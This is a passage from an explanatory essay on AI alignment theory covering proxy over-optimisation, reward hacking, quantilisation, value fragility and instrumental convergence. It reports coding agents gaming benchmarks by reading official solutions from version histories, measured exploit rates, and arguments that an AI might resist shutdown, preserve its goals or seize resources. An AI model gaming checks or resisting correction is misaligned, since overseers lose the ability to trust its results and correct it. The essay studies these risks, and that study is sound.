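Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option that scores 10 most likely has 5 units of true value and 5 of error, because two values of 5 are much more likely than a 10 and a 0. Selecting options with high scores therefore still selects for true value.

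If the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t², one option in a hundred has an error above 10, but only about one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5. Almost every option that scores 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error, and searching harder only finds bigger errors.

A distribution like this is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its original average as the threshold rises. When the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful for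 the true goal depends on the tail of the discrepancy between them. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for what Kwa and colleagues prove, because optimisation in their result ends up achieving nothing, whereas in the town it does unlimited damage.

Their other result concerns a common safeguard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to score highly by it. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

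KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

Q is the original model's distribution of outputs and P is the new one. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn a very high average score while the KL divergence between the two stays close to zero. Suppose the original model scores above a million once in a trillion outputs, and training raises the frequency to one in a thousand. The average score rises to about a thousand or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. The penalty stays small because the new model behaves exactly as before 99.9% of the time.

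Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. This is only partly reassuring, because their proof that light-tailed errors are safe also requires the errors to be independent of true value. They suspect that in practice the answers a reward model scores too highly also tend to be bad.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each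 proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

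The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the outputs are no better than the original model's. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

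Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, which is some evidence against the idea that a bigger model always exploits a proxy more. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure, as the language model moves towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which their models could not do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

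Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the amount of best-of-n selection that gave the highest gold score. That peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99 across their settings. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse, but for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), so the exact formula is still uncertain.

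### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking means raising a measured score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the intended task. Reward models are still easy to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to fool them. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. On one kind of attack, one model chose the good answer only 21% of the time. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

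AI agents that write software have more opportunities to cheat, since they can often find the answer or tamper with the tests. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed benchmarks. They counted an attempt as a violation only if they had evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited something relevant to its grade. The largest changes were on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where agents often found the official solution in the project's version history.

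| Model | Developer | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0% |

The cheating rate rose up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as we would expect if more capable agents find more flaws. It then fell, so rates need not keep rising with each generation. Some of the fall is an artefact, because a model that stops cheating may fail a task, and failed tasks are not counted. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because the models did not all have the same access to the internet and to version histories.

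How often a model cheats depends heavily on its opportunity to do so. Luo and colleagues cite figures from the evaluation organisation METR, which found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because o3 could see how the first set was scored. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict whether it would cheat in another.

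*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives more direct evidence about training. It found exploit rates ranging from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% rate of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that training a model hard against a score can make it more inclined to exploit scores, but this is a single comparison within one model family. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against combining rates from different tests into one figure, because they measure different things. None of these rates shows whether the models have a lasting goal of getting high scores.

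### Limiting the search

Searching less does not rule out this harm. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, and an extreme option usually is. If the town tells its AI to find at least 90 units of labour for food, both (90, 10) and (99.9, 0.1) meet the target, and the instruction gives it no reason to prefer (90, 10), the better option. The threshold model of Kwa and colleagues can also describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options. If errors are heavy-tailed and its standard is very high, such a satisficer does no better than average.

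Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with this by starting from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans that competent people would suggest. The agent ranks those actions by its proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely each was to begin with. Leaving aside ties, which the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also covers, the probability of choosing an action a is

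Q(a) = P(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

P(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution, so the risk of disaster grows by at most the same factor. If one human plan in a million would be disastrous, an agent that chooses from the best 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, and that a quantiliser stays fairly close to them.

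The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is, and nobody has one for tasks that no human knows how to do. The risk also accumulates. An agent that made 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Choosing q is also hard, because a large q gives little more than imitation, while a tiny q allows almost as much optimisation pressure as ordinary maximising. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when a quantilising agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

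Developers can instead stop training early or penalise distance from the original model with a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve the score at any given distance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimising a proxy that contains even a little information will improve on the starting point if the pressure is low enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. A developer would still have to find the right level of pressure without knowing the true value of the results.

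All these limits make an AI less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says a general limit on optimisation is unlikely to be worth the lost usefulness, because it would weaken the AI's planning even where planning is harmless. It discusses a narrower limit, in which training ignores results beyond a short period and relies on an overseer's approval to guide the longer term. This has prevented some multi-step reward hacking. However, the AI probably won't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer can't see why its early steps are worthwhile.

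### Correcting the proxy

People could also let the AI optimise and correct its goal as problems appear. In the town, somebody might notice at (90, 10) that medicine had become scarce and tell the AI to produce medicine instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this works. At each stage, people choose a proxy made up of the attributes for which a small increase would do the most good per unit of resources, and they replace it before the world has changed too much.

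The proof assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning it never sacrifices an omitted attribute without using the resources for its proxy. Without that assumption, the robot might destroy a great deal of medicine for a trivial gain in food, and switching it off immediately gives the best available guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. In the town, this robot would stop safely at (90, 10). But it would need to know what to leave alone, and designers omit things from a proxy largely because they cannot list or measure them.

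Fresh feedback brings diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model k times during training would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stay the same from round to round. Going from 1 round to 10 would therefore help as much as going from 10 to 100. Similarly, in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the KL distance that a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling that distance could mean going from a thousand comparisons to a million.

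Fixing one flaw may also leave another route to the same shortcut. Luo and colleagues describe a coding task in which agents could read hidden material in the version history. After a repair blocked that route, the task seemed secure because replaying the original exploit failed. But a second copy of the material remained elsewhere on the system, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. In another task, which involved reconstructing a robot's design, three models had passed by downloading a description of the robot. With the internet blocked, each model made three more attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded.

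Luo and colleagues could repair the tasks and run them again because cheating on a benchmark does little damage. Outside a test, people may not get a second attempt. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method requires that the robot change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and that it not hinder people from changing its goal.

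## Whether slightly different goals lead to very different futures

In the town with food and medicine, the AI did great harm when its goal left medicine out, but did fairly well when its goal gave medicine a tenth of the proper weight. Value fragility is the claim that the harmful case is the normal one, and that if an agent pursues its values very hard, the resulting future will be nearly worthless by the standards of another agent whose values are slightly different. Much of the pessimism about AI depends on this claim, because the orthogonality thesis implies only that an AI could have bad goals, not that nearly correct goals would lead to a bad future.

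### Yudkowsky's examples

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future that doesn't inherit human morals reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines minds that each lack one human value but have nearly all the others. A mind that never got bored might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about feelings, but not about what they refer to, might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that put no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible. He thinks more than one such omission would be this damaging, but not every one.

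Some people find this narrow-minded, because a galaxy full of beings unlike us might find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky would welcome such a galaxy, but he thinks the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and that such a universe will exist only if someone who wants it works to create it. He also thinks even boredom is less universal than it looks, because he expects most maximisers to explore only as much as is useful and then repeat the best option they have found.

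A commenter on the blog post *On the fragility of values* objects that people can produce a lot of something without valuing it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. But people produce carbon dioxide because it is a by-product of a cheap way to get energy. An AI that didn't value flourishing people would produce them only if they were an efficient means to something else, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that flourishing people hardly ever are.

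A better objection, from Grace, is that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human values. By that standard human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but machine-learning systems that generate faces hardly ever do. Someone writing down human values from memory, which seemed closer to the plan in 2009, might similarly forget boredom. Grace expects an AI that learns values from data to make smaller errors, such as valuing satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, and she doesn't know of any errors that small that would be catastrophic.

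### How small an error can be disastrous

Some small errors are harmless. Suppose an AI rates every possible outcome within ε of its true value. At worst, it overrates the outcome it chooses by ε and underrates the best outcome by ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, errors of up to 0.01 lose at most 0.02 of value, however hard the AI optimises. A disaster therefore requires the AI to be badly wrong about at least some outcomes.

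Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that it need not be wrong about many. In one of their models, n numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state of the world. Human values f and the AI's values g are continuous functions that each range from 0 to 1. Developers accept the AI if

Pr(|g(x) − f(x)| > α) < β

where x is a state drawn at random. However small α and β are, some g meets this standard and is still catastrophic, meaning that expected human value falls to its minimum as optimisation increases without limit. The proof starts with f and adds a thin spike at the worst possible state, so that the AI values this state most. A thin enough spike has almost no effect on the error rate.

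One example is an AI that sets railway switches. Thirty two-way switches can be set in more than a billion combinations, so an AI that misjudged only one of them would have an error rate below one in a billion. If that combination made two trains crash and the AI gave it the top score, the AI would choose it.

Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that values everything people value but makes different trade-offs. A restaurant AI might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet serve as many meals as possible with no satisfaction. Their theorem concerns the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the set of possible states is bounded, an AI that drives human value down to η or below can exist if and only if people value some state on the frontier at η or less. The theorem sets no limit on how differently the AI may weigh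 the attributes, so it doesn't show that a slight error in the weights is enough to cause this loss.

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strong enough. Grace could accept all their theorems and still expect an AI that learned human values to avoid disaster.

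Grace's comparison with faces leaves out optimisation. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser would look for the most facelike image possible. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, without constraining it to look natural, they tend to get noise and strange patterns. A network can therefore be accurate about ordinary images and badly wrong about the ones it scores highest. The comparison is good evidence about AIs that act in familiar situations, but weak evidence about an AI that searches for the best possible future.

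### Values on reflection

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility as the claim that, if any two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, we should expect a future very intensely optimised for one agent's values to be quite low in value by the other's. An agent's values on reflection are the consistent values it would endorse after an idealised process of thinking its values through. The definition applies to two humans as much as to a human and an AI.

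Whether value is fragile is a separate question from whether slightly different minds would reach different values on reflection. Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about many moral questions but would agree completely after enough thought. Value could still be fragile, because a third person who ended up with slightly different values might create a future that both of them would find worthless. Now suppose Anna and Ben would never quite agree, but each would be happy with the other's ideal future. Then their values would differ without being fragile. A slight difference between two people today gives each a reason to fear the other's ideal future only if their values would still differ after reflection and value is fragile.

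Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of the same person would often reach the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if other people's ideal futures were pretty great by his own standards.

Yudkowsky is less hopeful about AIs. He argues that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. An AI that reflected on its goals could therefore end up with almost any goals. Carlsmith points out that this seems to apply to people too. Two utilitarians might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might then find a universe optimised for the other's idea worthless. At its most extreme, this reasoning implies that each of us should trust only our present self with great power, since even reading a book might change our values a little. Anyone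 who wants to avoid that conclusion has to qualify the argument or give evidence that human values converge.

### From theory to practice

The fragility of value matters in practice only if agents settle on some set of values, pursue it to an extreme, and put no weight on what others want. These need not be the values they would endorse on reflection. An AI that fills the universe with paperclips is no better for us if it would have chosen a different goal after more thought. But an agent's values must be consistent enough to optimise, and it's unclear what extreme optimisation would mean for an agent with contradictory goals.

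Not every goal calls for extremes. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, an AI might get 99% of the value it could ever have from a very small amount of resources, and need whole galaxies only for the last 1%. Carlsmith also doubts that all sophisticated agents will maximise a single utility function, since some may care about how they act as well as the results.

The further apart two sets of values are, the less optimisation it takes for them to lead to very different futures. Even people who pursue human values only mildly make few paperclips, and a mild paperclip maximiser makes little that people care about. But these values are far apart, so the example doesn't show that slightly different values would have the same effect.

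The goals of average and total utilitarians are much closer, since one group wants the highest average welfare and the other the highest total. If the population is fixed, they agree about which outcomes are better, because raising the average also raises the total. But they would disagree if a powerful agent could create either a million people with a welfare of 100 each or ten trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. The smaller population has a hundred times the average welfare but only a hundred-thousandth of the total, so each group would think the other's choice lost nearly all the value that could have been achieved.

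Fragility can also hold in only one direction. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied by a universe full of them, while a paperclip maximiser would get almost nothing from a universe with only one. People who care only about preventing suffering would object to another agent's ideal future only if it contained suffering, so they would accept a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock.

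The most realistic case is an AI that developers train to be helpful, harmless and honest, but that learns a slightly distorted version of each idea. It would handle most ordinary requests almost exactly as the developers intended. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a roughly valueless world if it optimised for them extremely hard. He thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. He expects this approach to tolerate more error, because it depends mainly on how an AI judges its own actions rather than on which distant future it prefers. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it misclassifies some images that no human would. Similarly, an AI with an odd concept of honesty would be safe if it behaved well in every dangerous situation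 it met. Carlsmith admits that odd concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples happened not to rule out.

### A little niceness

An agent can also avoid fragility by putting some weight on what others want. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises W + U, where U is human values and W is something else. If creating a world that is good by human standards lowers W only a little, the AI will create one.

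The same reasoning works when the AI cares much less about people. Let it maximise W + wU, where w is the small weight it puts on human values. Suppose one available future has human value u and leaves W only c below its maximum. The future the AI chooses must then satisfy

U ≥ u − c/w

Otherwise the other future would have scored higher. For example, let W be the fraction of the universe that consists of paperclips, and suppose people could have a future worth 90 out of 100 with a billionth of the universe, so c is a billionth. If w is one ten-billionth, c/w is 10, so people get a future worth at least 90 − 10 = 80. If w is a trillionth, c/w is 1,000 and the formula guarantees nothing.

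This works best when the AI's other wants take few resources to satisfy, because it then gives up little by leaving resources to people. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, which developers could easily arrange. Niceness works less well when human wants take a lot of resources to satisfy. Someone who hopes for galaxies full of happy people would get very little of what they want from a billionth of the universe. A weak concern may also never affect what an agent does, just as Carlsmith might wish every ant well but always have more important things to do.

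Yudkowsky and Soares think such hopes are mostly an illusion. The formula assumes the AI has all human values at a low weight. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they argue that an AI with some humanlike values would be quite different. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the morality of the 2020s forever, or count all animals almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes. Its other preferences might lead it to edit people, much as people might edit agonising parasites out of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy if people got only a millionth of the universe, even if the AI gave them exactly what they wanted.

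In most of these examples, the AI acts on its own idea of what people want and doesn't let them correct it. An AI that really cared about what people want would have a reason to ask them first, and they would object to nearly everything on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could in theory build an AI that aims at whatever humans mean, without anyone listing every human value, but they don't believe that current methods can produce one. So the fragility claim would be false for an AI with the right kind of niceness, but it might still hold for one with a vague fondness for humans, and nobody can work out from the formula whether training will produce the first kind or the second.

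### Many agents

Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for the common feeling that many agents without your values would shape a better future than a single one would. The many agents might divide up the universe and each optimise its own part, or agree on a combined set of goals and act as one agent. Hoping that one of them shares your values contradicts the assumption that none does, and an exact match would be unlikely anyway. Rivals might also keep each agent from reaching extremes, but Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example, because an agent with less power still does the best it can with what it has.

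The strongest argument for having many agents rests on how they treat one another. An agent that needs others to cooperate benefits from a reputation for treating them well, and agents shaped by such pressures may come to value good treatment for its own sake. Agents that want to keep their own share may support a general rule against taking anyone's, which would also protect the weak. Laws and moral norms usually let even a completely selfish person do quite well today, though he lives among billions of people who could easily take all he owns. A group is also less likely to overlook something important. For example, some agents may object to endless repetition even if others don't mind it.

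But the selfish man has legal rights and can work, so he isn't powerless. Rivalry among the other agents might even hurt a powerless person, since agents that used no resources to help the weak could outcompete those that did. The number of agents matters less than whether they have rules that protect outsiders. And if all the agents learned their values from similar training, those values might all leave out the same thing.

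### The human future from an AI's side

Yudkowsky's essay is about what people would think of a future that an AI created. If a small difference in values can ruin a future for either side, an AI has just as much reason to dislike a future that people create. A paperclip maximiser would find almost nothing of worth in a universe full of friendship and music. Even an AI with nearly human values might think people had wasted the universe if they used other AIs to optimise it for human values. Carlsmith points out that an AI would then have more to gain by taking control.

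The same exceptions apply to how an AI would fare in a future controlled by people. People might never optimise the universe to an extreme, or might do so only after the period the AI cares about. They might also be nice to AIs, and Carlsmith suggests that people make credible commitments to share power. An AI whose goals take few resources to satisfy might get most of what it wanted from a small share, but a paperclip maximiser would still prefer to have everything.

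## Instrumental convergence: the same means for different goals

A paperclip maximiser would rather have the whole universe than a share of it. If instrumental convergence holds, so that agents with very different final goals pursue many of the same instrumental goals, an AI might want a great deal of the world for almost any goal, not only for one as strange and insatiable as making paperclips. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, people might switch it off, and people and their cities are made of matter it could use. It might cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits, and turn on them as soon as it expected to do better without them.

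Value fragility concerns how bad a future might be once an AI has optimised it, while instrumental convergence concerns what the AI would do while pursuing its goal. If a strong version of instrumental convergence is true, an AI could come into conflict with people even without a cruel or odd goal, so developers could not make it safe just by choosing a goal that sounds harmless.

### The two lists

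Omohundro argued that, without careful design, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He listed six "basic drives" that an advanced AI would tend to have: to improve itself, to choose rationally, to keep its utility function, to protect itself, to acquire resources and use them efficiently, and to avoid "counterfeit utility", a high score that a system gives itself without achieving anything.

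Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency, not an urge. Some readers objected that the word suggests human motivation. According to *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, Bostrom restated the drives as instrumental values for a similar reason. He listed five of these values.

| Means | Why it would help | A case where it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | The agent's only goal is to stop existing |
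| Goal preservation | An agent whose goal changes will stop working towards the present one | Others will cooperate only if the agent changes its goal |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better plans | The upgrade takes longer than the task |
| Better technology | The agent can do more with what it has | Existing tools are good enough |
| Resources | Energy, matter and money are useful for most projects, and the agent can trade what it doesn't need | The goal needs very little |

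Bostrom claims only that these things would help across a wide range of goals and situations, so the exceptions do not refute him.

Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that philosophers had used this kind of argument before, for more hopeful purposes. John Rawls held that people want certain "primary goods", such as rights and income, whatever their idea of a good life, and he used this to defend principles of justice. On a common reading, Kant argued that everyone has reason to want a world where people help one another, because everyone will sometimes need help. But Kant's argument applies to beings of limited strength and intelligence, and a superintelligence might not need anyone's help.

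### Three claims in one thesis

Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains an inference. It begins with the claim that some things would raise an agent's chance of success, and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the premise from the conclusion, and Thorstad adds a stronger claim that the argument for catastrophe needs:

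1. Certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

It is fairly easy to argue that certain means would help, and one can even make it true by definition. If power is the ability to get what you want at no cost, more power is always useful. But Gallow remarks that cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody expects AIs to hoard them.

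An agent may not pursue everything that would help it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. He also gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Suppose that better route-planning software would save it five minutes but take an hour to write. The AI should set off at once. If it had to fetch milk every day, the software would save as much time as it took to write after twelve trips. So an agent with a long-term goal has more reason to pursue the things on Bostrom's list than an agent with a short-term one.

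Some people have told Gallow that acquiring resources and technology would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about the agent's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because two of the things that put him off becoming a billionaire are the time it would take and the risk of failure, and greater ability would reduce both, whatever the agent wanted.

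Even apart from these drawbacks, we learn little about what an agent with several goals will do from an argument about what helps with a single goal. Thorstad, for example, has other values that keep him from robbing banks. Pursuing some power is also very different in degree from pursuing all of it. Like most people, Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people would seek money or power in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

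An AI might lack these scruples, but then much of the argument depends on what the AI values. The thesis was supposed to predict what an AI would do without our knowing what it wanted. The more extreme the predicted behaviour, the more we need to know about the AI's other values.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He grants Bostrom that Sia would have desires at all and that, without careful design, we should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible desires, though he thinks people could reasonably dispute both points. He then asks whether we could still predict anything about Sia's choices.

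In the model, a "world" W is a complete way for things to turn out, including what Sia does. Sia's desires are a function D that gives each world a number, and a higher number means that Sia likes the world more. Gallow makes three main assumptions about our uncertainty:

- We expect Sia to like every world equally, so each D(W) has the same mean.
- Our uncertainty is symmetric, so Sia is as likely to like a world by some amount more than the mean as by the same amount less.
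- The values are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about any other.

In any one-off choice, therefore, Sia is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, even if A is "acquire resources" and B is "do nothing". With three or more options, however, some may be more likely than others to rank first, and Gallow finds three such biases.

The first is towards options that leave less to chance. If the values of D are also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about Sia's expected utility for A has standard deviation

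σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia chooses A. Suppose A leads to one world for certain, while B and C could each lead to any of four different worlds with equal probability. The standard deviation is σ for A and σ/2 for each of the others. The expected utility of B or C is an average of four random numbers, which tends to be middling, so B and C are seldom either excellent or terrible for Sia, while A often is. Sia would choose A about 40% of the time, and B and C about 30% each. A is also the likeliest to be Sia's least favourite.

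The second bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia must choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires in a way that would make it choose *a*. Keeping them lets it get whichever of *a* and *b* it likes better, while changing them leaves only *a*. Sia may also care about whether its desires change. It then has three worlds to compare, two where it keeps its desires and one where it changes them. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, Sia still keeps its desires two times out of three.

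The same reasoning produces a bias towards having more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends as soon as it takes one. On the first day Sia compares that day's prize with the best of the other nine, so it has a 90% probability of waiting. An agent that chose a complete plan at the start would also probably wait, because only one of the possible plans takes the prize on the first day.

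Gallow does not find a general tendency towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technology or resource acquisition. The bias towards keeping options open doesn't always favour staying alive. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing risks death but opens up more possible choices, so the bias favours playing. Cognitive enhancement might even conflict with the bias against chance, since Sia can't easily predict what it would choose after becoming cleverer.

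It is also unclear whether any of the biases favours getting rid of people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to remove them would depend on how they fought back. People might threaten Sia's future choices, but they also create choices that Sia would not otherwise face. And a bias can make an option more likely than others without making it likely. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

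A critic of the paper objected that the model leaves out the main reason for instrumental convergence, which is that an agent can improve its position before pursuing its goal. For example, suppose a traveller has ten days to reach a randomly chosen village on a road with 100 villages a mile apart. On foot, the traveller can cover a mile a day and reach only the first ten villages. A traveller who spends the first day getting a bicycle can then ride up to 11 miles a day and reach any of the first 99. For 89 of the 100 villages, a successful plan has to begin with getting the bicycle. Yet a random goal is just as likely to favour one particular ride to village 70 as one particular walk to village 7. Gallow's result about pairs of plans is therefore compatible with strong convergence on the first step.

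Gallow replied that his results do cover long sequences of actions, because an agent that fixes a complete plan at the start is making a one-off choice. He accepted that an early step will appear in more plans if it opens up more options, which makes Sia more likely to take it. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes Sia less likely to choose any one of them, and he did not know which effect would be larger.

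The example of the road points to another disagreement, over whether an agent cares only about outcomes or also about how it reaches them. The bicycle is so useful because the traveller cares only about where it ends up. If it had random preferences about every detail of the journey, and there were as many different journeys on foot as by bicycle, it would have no special reason to get a bicycle. Gallow lets Sia care about how it gets its results, since a real agent might. For example, an AI that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to take time off to seize more computers. But an agent that cares mainly about distant outcomes has much more reason to improve its position first, and mathematical theorems about power make this precise.

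The independence assumption also rules out most of the goals that worry people. A paperclip maximiser likes a world with a million paperclips and likes one with a million and one slightly more. In Gallow's model, how much Sia likes the first world is independent of how much it likes the second, so its desires look more like a list of random numbers than a goal anyone could describe. Gallow chose the assumption to avoid favouring some desires over others, and he asked his critics what distribution they would use instead. The obvious candidate is the distribution of goals that training produces, but nobody can work that out from decision theory.

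### Would a rational agent keep its goal?

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument for it. An agent wholly intent on maximising a utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would change that function, because it would then stop maximising what it now wants to maximise.

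*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to the ends you have, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, when she has no cake to eat, she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. On their view, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has, because she no longer has the goal when her friend offers the cake.

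Southan and colleagues claim that an agent that abandoned its goal would not be making an instrumental mistake. They do not deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that AIs will abandon their goals.

A critic replied with a version of their example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is neglecting something necessary to make it blue.

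Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of the means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. By the time the wall is left unfinished, Marian no longer wants it blue, so she never fails at a goal she has. The critic answered that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it ever fails, and that Marian can see on the first day that the button is necessary.

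Other readers thought the argument worked only for short-sighted agents. They contrasted two ways in which an agent might score the future:

Fixed standard: V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

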